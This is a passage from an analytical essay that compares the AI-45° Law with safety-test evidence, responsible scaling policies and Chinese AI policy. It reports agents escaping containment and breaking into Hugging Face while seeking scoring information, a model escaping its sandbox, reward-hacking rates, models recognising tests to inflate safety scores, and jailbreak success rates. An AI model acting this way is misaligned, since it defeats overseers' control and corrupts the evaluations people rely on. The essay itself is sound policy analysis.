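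Concordia AI's comparison of reasoning models with other models bears more directly on the law. Reasoning models scored far higher on capability but roughly the same on safety, and they made up most of the models on the risk frontier. This pattern is inconsistent with the law whatever units are used to measure capability and safety. It is the clearest support for Zhou in either organisation's work, though it compares two groups of models at one time and does not follow a single group over several years.

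Some of the underlying tests measure safeguards instead of dangerous skill, which avoids the problem with CyBench. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the time, and 35 percent of models refused less than 20 percent of the time. Refusals of dangerous chemistry questions had hardly improved in a year. Four models had overtaken human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols, and the best score on a test of exploiting software weaknesses had risen from 55.4 to 91.7. The first report therefore found weak safeguards in biology and chemistry, where models' abilities were growing or already at expert level.

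The later reports are less uniform. In May 2026 Concordia AI announced that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. On 19 July it launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference. The next month it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models were past its key threshold. This rise is far steeper than the 17 to 50 percent in the first report. But a new version of a platform can bring new tests as well as new models, so the figure describes a trend only if Concordia AI scored the old and new models in the same way.

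### Reading a trend from test scores

All of these testers had a prior interest in the subject. The Shanghai laboratory proposed the law and then looked for the imbalance it describes. Concordia AI wrote the risk framework with the laboratory, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. The Future of Life Institute, which grades companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), is an American non-profit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk. Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades on 37 indicators, relying largely on public documents and a survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Four of the nine companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not respond to the survey. A company that discloses little may get a poor grade either because its practices are poor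 or because the reviewers could not see better ones.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the safety start-up Gray Swan, is a newer source of independent results, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public evaluations itself, although it has developed new benchmarks with the chip maker Nvidia, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia does not appear to have received favorable treatment, since one of its models came last on prompt injection.

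Tests also become less useful as models improve. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." On CyBench, for example, Concordia AI recorded a rise in the top score from 25 to 40 percent in a year, and Mythos then completed every task. The test can no longer detect gains in capability, so a safety score based on it cannot fall any further. Testers have to add harder tasks, as the laboratory did when it expanded its set of attack scenarios to 32 environments, but the new scores are then not directly comparable with the old ones. Running a few older models through each new test would link the two sets of results at modest cost.

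Some models can tell when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this has become more common and that dangerous abilities could escape detection as a result. It can also distort the trend in safety scores, as well as the scores themselves. Suppose a model behaves safely 99 percent of the time when it recognises a test and 90 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 10 percent of the tests, it will score 90.9 percent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 60 percent of them, it will score 95.4 percent. The developer could report a gain of 4.5 percentage points even though the model treats its users no differently.

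Most errors of this kind make safety look better than it is. Where safety scores stay flat, this strengthens Zhou's case, because actual safety may be falling. It is also a reason to doubt reports of improvement more than reports of stagnation.

Evaluators usually assess one model when its developer releases it to the public. For risks from misalignment, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found it much more promising to assess a whole company at regular intervals (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026). Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a graph of released models won't show a danger that arises in that period.

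### Safeguards against misuse

Misuse is where the claim that safety lags looks weakest, at least for the best-protected models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round the safeguards of the later one. The same publication, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, records vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second update, likewise found prompt injection succeeding less often, while skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time if they had ten tries. (In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will read.)

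Gray Swan's figures from November 2026 suggest further progress and also show why attackers' persistence matters. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7 percent chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4 percent chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 44 percent against Gemini 4 Neon and 13 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failure, and iAfrica notes that the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

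Capability was rising too. AISI found that models could complete fewer than 5 percent of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and over 40 percent by the time of its report. In computer security, models went from apprentice-level tasks to tasks that usually require ten years' experience. There is no common measure for comparing these gains with a fortyfold increase in the effort needed for a jailbreak, which may more than offset them or fall far short. The evidence therefore shows that these safeguards are improving, but not that they are keeping pace with capability.

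Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found them generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones. Prompt-injection attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A year earlier, Concordia AI had found open and closed models generally similar in safety, so either the gap has widened or the two organisations measured different weaknesses. Open models accounted for about a third of usage on OpenRouter, a large platform, by late 2025, according to data that Shanghai AI Lab cites. An average across all models would combine two quite different trends, and Zhou's description fits the open models better.

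### Loss of control

Zhou's claim has its strongest support in the evidence on loss of control. This risk showed the largest rise in Concordia AI's first report, and safety in this area was stagnating in spring 2026. The first report also included a test of honesty, because a dishonest model may mislead people about its abilities or actions. Only four models scored above 80, and 30 percent scored below 50. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the industry's weakest category was existential safety, or protection against disasters that could end or permanently cripple humanity. According to Axios, the index gives companies credit for studying models' internal workings and monitoring their reasoning, but rates these measures as inadequate to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control.

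That judgement concerns systems that may not exist yet, and the institute had reached its general view long before this index. The behaviour of AI agents in the summer of 2026 provides evidence that depends less on a reviewer's outlook. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* calls it a loss-of-control incident. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be seeking information about how the evaluation was scored. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports escapes by internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its sandbox, the closed environment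 meant to contain it, during a test in the United Kingdom.

A few incidents cannot establish how often agents misbehave. Companies were running far more agents than in earlier years, and the agents were more capable, so serious incidents would have increased even if the tendency to misbehave had stayed constant. Most of the agents in earlier evaluations could not have broken into another company if they had tried. The incidents do show that containment failed at several developers once the models were strong enough to test it. On a graph of safety against capability, that counts as safety falling behind, even if the agents were no more inclined to misbehave than before.

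The lag differs between developers. Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score without doing the task properly. METR thought something similar had drawn the agents to Hugging Face. iAfrica reports that across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Google's later Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent. Neon belongs to a different line of models, so this is not a clean comparison of old with new. It does show that the same developer can produce very different results within a few months, and evidently greater capability does not necessarily increase reward hacking.

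However, a good evaluation record offers limited reassurance. OpenAI's models kept some of the lowest risk indices on Concordia AI's platform in 2025, but the following summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8 percent, about ten runs would involve cheating if a developer ran 1,200 agents.

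## How the law compares with responsible scaling policies

Responsible scaling policies cover what a developer should do when tests show that safety has fallen behind, which the AI-45° Law does not specify. Developers publish these policies, which tie further development or release to safeguards once their models reach set capability thresholds.

A complete policy has four parts. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It tests its models against the threshold. It describes the safeguards it would need above the threshold, and it promises to stop something, usually release or further training, if those safeguards are not ready. Let C be a model's ability in one dangerous field, T the threshold, M the safeguards in place and R the safeguards required:

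If C ≥ T and M < R, stop.

Responsible scaling policies avoid most of the 45° line's difficulty with units, because a developer compares each capability only with a threshold for that capability, and safeguards only with a list of safeguards.

### METR's idea and Anthropic's pledge

The AI evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed responsible scaling policies in September 2023. Its outline asked developers to say which abilities would be too dangerous to handle with their current protections, how they would test for those abilities, and how they would respond. As part of that response, developers had to be ready to pause if they could not build better protections in time. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted an immediate moratorium and to people who thought it too early for one, because both groups could agree on the conditions for a pause without agreeing on when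 those conditions would arise.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind that month. Its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, were modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, allowed the company to deploy or even store a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. Storage mattered because anyone who stole the weights could use the model without Anthropic's restrictions. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance or, failing that, had to impose stronger restrictions. A footnote, present since version 2.0 of October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures.

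Yang and colleagues wrote their position paper in December 2024, when a similar version of Anthropic's policy was in force. They intended the yellow line to "complement and extend" existing frameworks, and named Anthropic's as their example. It is fair to say that the line complements the policy, since both call for closer scrutiny once a model passes a capability threshold. The claim that it extends the policy is harder to justify, because the paper sets no threshold for any particular ability, lists no safeguards and gives no rule for stopping, while Anthropic's policy already did all three. The paper's main addition is the diagram around the line, which relates a threshold to the general balance between safety and capability.

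### Version 3.0 and the end of the pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite of its responsible scaling policy. It had previously promised, apart from the exception in that footnote, to reduce the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now holds that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which might make the world less safe.

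Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as its present ones. Its recommendation to the industry is much more demanding. Even well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to break the safeguards or steal the model, which would probably take security close to SL4, the second-highest level in the research organisation RAND's scheme. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

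An appendix sets out when competitors' behaviour would oblige Anthropic to act:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
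| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table does not cover a close competitor with weak safeguards, or one whose safeguards Anthropic cannot assess. Anthropic has not promised to delay in these situations, which are also the most likely ones. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so clear evidence of a long lead will be rare. Strong evidence about every competitor's safety measures may be even rarer.

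Anthropic still says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations, and in version 3.1 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But any company has that freedom without a policy. METR's original idea was that companies would give up some of their discretion over whether to pause in advance, before commercial pressure made stopping difficult.

### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

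The "highly capable" models in the appendix are those that cross the threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI could plausibly account for much of a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, which is more than it may sound. Anthropic's illustration starts with computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improving threefold in a year:

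- Normal progress in one year: 3 × 3 = 9
- Progress at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81

An 81-fold gain equals two years of normal progress, because each year's ninefold gain multiplies the last. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily produce that gain, since research can also depend on the available computing power.

This threshold is closer to Zhou's graph than tests of hacking or biology are, because it concerns how fast capability is growing. It is also hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In July it changed the definition again. Under the new definition, the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall rate of progress stays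 level. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue without accelerating, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement.

Four months later the company decided that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, in which the company said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged, with some uncertainty, not to meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

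METR, an outside reviewer, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) five days before the amendment. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In the same essay, Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of his minimum. According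 to Mathur, the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had raised the standard it must meet before training.

The delay looks very much like what Zhou asked for, since Anthropic held back capability and shifted effort to safety until safety could catch up. It also shows that a company can slow down without having promised to unconditionally. Amodei presented the delay as a choice that no incident had prompted, and nothing in the appendix clearly required it. The delay is therefore good evidence of Anthropic's intentions in November 2026, but weak evidence of what the policy would make a less willing management do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down enough to build it safely.

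### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, because it could do harm before anyone outside the company had used it. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

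OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI was already dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company strengthened its monitoring and began to rewrite the framework. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring takes about 20 percent extra computing power, a figure that can be compared directly with the computing power used for capability work.

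By November OpenAI had safety controls at each stage from a model's training to its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before employees can use a research model and another before the public can. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it keeps frontier models off the live internet. It had also paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These controls depend on a model's stage as well as its abilities, so they could catch a danger that no capability threshold covers.

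Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version added one for harmful manipulation. DeepMind runs early-warning tests, meant to alert it before a model reaches a level, and then draws up a response plan. In the February 2025 version, DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. By April 2025, all three companies had left themselves room to do less if their rivals did.

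### How well the frameworks hold up

Independent scores for these frameworks are low. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored only 52 percent.

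These scores predate the 2026 revisions, and they assess written policies, which may not match how companies behave. The criteria may also be too demanding for a young industry that cannot calculate the chance of an accident the way aircraft makers can. Still, even the highest-scoring developers lacked nearly two thirds of what the assessors wanted. The AI-45° Law would probably score lower on the same criteria because it names no thresholds or safeguards, though Zhou did not offer it as a procedure for managing risk.

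A more specific criticism is that a framework may not specify how sure a developer must be that its safeguards work. A developer that promises "sufficient" safeguards can then keep its promise by changing what it counts as sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique from April 2025, found the new version better organised than the old one and better on the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But it found that the sections on safeguards did not generally specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

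In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its own compliance with its responsible scaling policy over the first year, and reported small breaches. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the breaches had posed little risk to its models' safety. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer, which it did not know how to measure with confidence.

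Revising a safety policy can be a reasonable way to correct an unworkable rule, but it also lets a company bring its commitments into line with its practice without changing the practice. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. OpenAI began rewriting its framework just as a model approached the highest threshold. Some of the changes made the rules stricter. An April 2026 amendment, for example, gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, the power to request outside reviews. But a threshold gives outsiders less protection than its wording suggests if the developer can change it as a model approaches it.

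### A slope and a gate

The Shanghai laboratory's framework of July 2025 belongs in the comparison too, since it replaced the 45° line with zones:

| | AI-45° Law | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Framework of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose models | Everyone's | Anthropic's | Those of any developer that adopts it |
| When safety work is due | All the time | At thresholds, with published goals in between | When a model enters the yellow or red zone |
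| Limit on safety | Safety should not stay ahead of capability for long | None | None |
| If safety falls behind | Return to the line before long | Report the risk; promised delays only in certain situations | Restrict a yellow model; suspend work on a red one, its release, or both |
| Who decides | Nobody specified | The chief executive and a designated safety officer, with the board and trust in some cases | Normally the developer |

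In a hypothetical series, five successive models score 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70 on a test of biological skill, and the danger begins at 60. If the AI-45° Law requires equal gains in safety and capability, the developer must add 15 points of safety with each new model. Under a responsible scaling policy with a threshold at 60, the developer only has to test the first four models, but needs the full set of safeguards for the fifth.

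A responsible scaling policy directs effort at the specific danger, but it can leave the developer unprepared. If the safeguards take a year to build and a new model arrives every four months, work has to start three models early, when the score is only 25 and nothing seems wrong. Under the AI-45° Law, the developer would already have been working on safety by then, but not necessarily on biological risks, because improvements in privacy or politeness could have raised the safety score by the same amount.

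Anthropic has partly dealt with the problem of late starts by adding continuous work to its thresholds. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable, rather than "hard commitments". One goal, set in February 2026, was to develop an automated method of finding jailbreaks in the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared its system with bounties run between April and September and completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Like a developer following the law, Anthropic did this work without waiting for a model to cross a threshold.

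The two approaches have therefore become more alike. Anthropic has added steady effort to the gates it began with, and the Shanghai laboratory, which began with steady effort, now has gates too.

The law and responsible scaling policies still differ widely on the upper limit. A company that follows a responsible scaling policy can exceed the safety its thresholds require for as long as it likes. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally does limit caution, but it would no longer apply if every competitor agreed to stop, whereas Zhou's ceiling would still count against a long halt in which safety kept improving. OpenAI's latest wording conflicts with the ceiling more directly. The company writes that "our ability to understand, align, and secure" its models "must stay ahead" of their capabilities, which would put a developer permanently above the 45° line.

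### Who is bound and who checks

Zhou's law applies to AI as a whole, while Anthropic's policy binds only Anthropic. Neither a laboratory in Shanghai nor Anthropic can stop other developers from releasing a dangerous model, so both approaches need another authority to apply them to every developer. Anthropic suggests that third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. Mathur reports that Amodei now wants regulators to be able to block the training or use of a model when its risks are unacceptable.

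For now, most of the checking happens inside the companies. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to go ahead. If they justify going ahead largely by the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve. At least 200 employees see the report without redactions, and employees can report breaches anonymously. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, though not of whether its judgements were right.

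A Risk Report must have a full outside review if it covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out so much that an independent researcher could not assess its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. METR's review in November went further than the usual assessment of a released model, because METR saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. Even so, few others could check METR's reasoning. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions had made this harder, but defended them, saying that a full account of what was speeding up Anthropic's research could help others go faster.

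The law has no arrangement comparable to a responsible scaling policy. Yang and colleagues recommend involving governments, companies, universities and civil society in governing AI, and managing each system from development until retirement. But they don't say who should measure a developer's position on the graph or what should happen if the result is bad.

The framework of July 2025 comes much closer to a responsible scaling policy. It has thresholds, tests, safeguards for the yellow zone and a condition for stopping in the red zone. It lacks only a company that has promised to follow it, so it is best described as a template for such a policy. On paper, its stopping rule is now firmer than Anthropic's, because the instruction to suspend a red-zone model makes no exception for a competitor. No model reached the red zone in the 2025 tests, so the rule did not require anyone to suspend one.

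### A dangerous biological ability without safeguards

To see how the law and responsible scaling policies differ, suppose a developer finishes training a model and finds that it can guide someone with an undergraduate degree in biology through making and releasing a known pathogen. The classifiers meant to block such requests still fail too often, and improving them will take three months. A competitor is about to release a model of similar ability.

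A developer breaks the AI-45° Law only if the model's overall safety is too low for its overall capability, or has been for too long. Good results on privacy, bias and honesty might keep the model near the 45° line. If they didn't, Zhou still allows short-term departures, and three months could easily count as short. Under the 2024 yellow line, the developer would need more rigorous assurance but would not have to withhold the model. A conscientious developer would surely withhold it anyway, though more out of common sense than because of the law.

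Under the July 2025 framework, good results in other areas could not compensate for the biological danger. The developer would have to restrict the model if it judged the risk to be in the yellow zone, and at least suspend its release if it judged the risk to be in the red zone. The framework doesn't define the zones numerically, so the outcome depends heavily on the developer's judgement.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the clearest rule for this case. The company could not release the model until the classifiers or equally good interim measures were ready, and it had to protect the stored weights in the meantime. Anthropic could have loosened this rule in response to the competitor's launch only if the competitor's model had passed the threshold without equivalent safeguards. In a similar case that May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not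 rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to maintain those protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, regardless of what competitors do. Releasing the model with worse classifiers would break that plan, so for this familiar danger the policy still works much like a gate. But the policy's promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. A model could be very dangerous in biology without meeting that definition, and the appendix would then not apply to it.

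The gap matters more if the model could help a well-funded team develop a new pathogen with effects as bad as those of COVID-19. At that threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. If those protections proved too weak against such a team, or if SL4 security were a year away, the industry recommendations would call for more, but Anthropic has made no firm commitment to wait. The chief executive and the safety officer would decide whether to wait. If the company released a model significantly more capable than those it had already assessed, it would have to publish an analysis, so the public would at least learn of the risk, which the law does not provide for.

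OpenAI's framework would require sufficient safeguards before release if the model reached the High level. OpenAI might then have grounds to adjust the requirement if the competitor had launched a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### Differential technological development

A third idea, differential technological development, resembles the law more than a responsible scaling policy does, because it also concerns relative rates of progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *Existential Risks* (2002), proposing to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) turns the idea into advice for governments and research funders on the order in which technologies should arrive.

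Zhou compares two properties of AI, whereas Bostrom compares different technologies. Suppose a country installs equipment that detects new pathogens in sewage, builds factories that can produce a vaccine within weeks, and requires companies that make DNA to screen their orders. A model that helps people make pathogens would then be less dangerous, although its capability and safety scores would not have changed. This is progress under differential development, but the 45° graph cannot show it. Anthropic's plan to advise policymakers on early detection of biological threats is an example of differential development, even though it is part of a scaling policy.

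Under differential development, protective technology should arrive before dangerous technology, with as long a lead as possible, rather than advance at the same speed. The idea therefore has no counterpart to Zhou's ceiling. It can also be a reason to oppose safety work that the law would support. If a better training method makes a model both safer and far more useful for designing weapons, its safety and capability scores may rise together, as they should under the law, while the dangerous technology arrives sooner.

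The law is hardest to apply when the same technology can be used for both defense and attack. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and Amodei described the number as representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry. An attacker with the same model could have looked for the same problems. Whether the model made those systems safer depended largely on who used it first, so a developer could help by giving defenders access a few months before everyone else. Early access would not change the model's capability or safety, so its point on Zhou's graph would not move.

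## How the law fits Chinese policy and who follows it

There is no good evidence that the AI-45° Law has shaped Chinese policy, and nearly everyone known to use it works at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The law is easy to mistake for official policy because the government was already using a similar formula for AI when Zhou gave his speech.

### The development-and-security formula

Chinese officials say they put equal weight on development and security (发展和安全并重), or coordinate the two (统筹发展和安全). Xi Jinping called for attention to both at the first meeting of the Communist Party's National Security Commission in April 2014, and his report to the 2017 party congress made coordinating them a major principle of government. The formula did not begin with AI, and it applies to food, energy and finance as much as to technology.

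The formula had entered AI policy by October 2023, when China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative about nine months before Zhou's speech. In the initiative, which it later submitted to a United Nations commission on science and technology, China (2025) asks every country to uphold the principle of equal weight. In a guide to AI standards, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the government tells officials to "coordinate high-quality development and high-level security". The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) likewise aims to "fully unleash the potential of AI" while keeping it safe, controllable and fair.

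Zhou's law fits this formula well. If development means capability and security means safety, a 45° line is a natural way to show equal weight on a graph. The formula may also explain why the law puts a ceiling on safety. That ceiling is hard to justify on technical grounds, but it fits a policy that treats development as a duty. Zhou runs a state-backed institute and must have known the formula, though that doesn't show he derived the law from it.

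"Development" and "security" in the formula cover much more than the two axes of Zhou's graph. Development includes economic growth, so a country develops when more factories use AI, even if the models stay the same. Security includes the security of the state. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling warning about AI risk"), an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, China's latest official framework lists supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls among the risks inherent in AI. A Chinese company that replaced its American chips with domestic ones would be more secure in this sense. But its model would be just as likely to help someone make a pathogen, so the model would not move up Zhou's graph.

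The law also makes two claims that the formula does not. First, Zhou and his colleagues want safety and capability to advance at the same rate, whereas "equal weight" only describes how much importance officials should give each. A ministry could truthfully say it gave them equal importance while capability pulled far ahead, perhaps because safety was the harder problem.

The law also adds the claim that safety is now behind capability. The formula describes how to govern at any time and does not assess the present. For example, *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025) describes the country's objective as seizing the opportunities of rapid progress "while guarding against the risks of unchecked development". An official could agree with that whether safety was ahead or behind. If Zhou is right, equal effort from now on may not be enough, and developers would have to favour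 safety until it caught up.

Official policy leans towards innovation. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, calls for equal weight on development and safety, but the same sentence makes AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). The framework also describes risk prevention as the starting point and goal of governance, which softens this ranking but doesn't remove it. Zhou's complaint that safety lags is mildly critical by comparison, though he expressed it in terms officials would find familiar.

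### Three versions of a governance framework

TC260 has published a new version of its framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, explained the changes to state television in an interview that 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again") republished. His account and those of SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, give this history:

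| Version | Release | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Focuses on risks inherent in AI and risks from its use |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Adds principles for grading risks; gives more attention to knock-on effects on jobs and ethics |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Treats AI agents and robots as separate sources of risk |

Version 1.0 of the framework came out two months after Zhou's speech. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners summarises it as stressing that development and security "should be advanced together", which closely resembles the law. But the Global AI Governance Initiative is a more likely source for the idea than the speech. SESEC's English edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), states that TC260 wrote the framework to implement that initiative, which already contained the principle of giving development and security equal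 weight.

By 2025 the drafters were more worried about extreme risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The clearest link between the laboratory and an official text is a commentary on this version by Wang Yingchun, a researcher from the laboratory who wrote the law's position paper with three others. The internet regulator published the commentary on its website. China Daily reports that Wang called the new version a "major leap" because its aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The regulator evidently valued his opinion, but he was commenting on a finished document, and the remarks China Daily reports are about control, not about safety and capability advancing at equal rates.

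Version 3.0 comes closer to Zhou's concern with speed. Its preface warns that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether humans can still foresee and control the technology's speed and direction. One of the document's five principles is to prevent loss of control.

In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 focuses on"), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft version 3.0, describes governance that "runs alongside" AI, so that the framework and the technology develop in step. This is the nearest official parallel to the 45° line, but it is about rules keeping pace with AI, not safety keeping pace with capability. TC260 could update the framework every September while the models became less safe.

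Another official, Wang Zhiwei, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Like Zhou, he was describing safety work that had fallen behind, although he was talking about compliance checks rather than AI as a whole.

Version 3.0 is closer in method to the laboratory's risk zones than to the 45° line. It sorts risks into five grades, and the measures should match the grade. A very capable system in a harmless job would therefore need few safeguards, whereas the law would require its safety to match its capability.

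Neither the preface of version 3.0 nor the titles of its principles mention the AI-45° Law. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice, doesn't mention it either, and traces the document to the Global AI Governance Initiative and the two earlier versions. The similarities could easily have arisen independently, since Zhou and the drafters were responding to the same technology with the same official vocabulary.

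### Xi Jinping on human control

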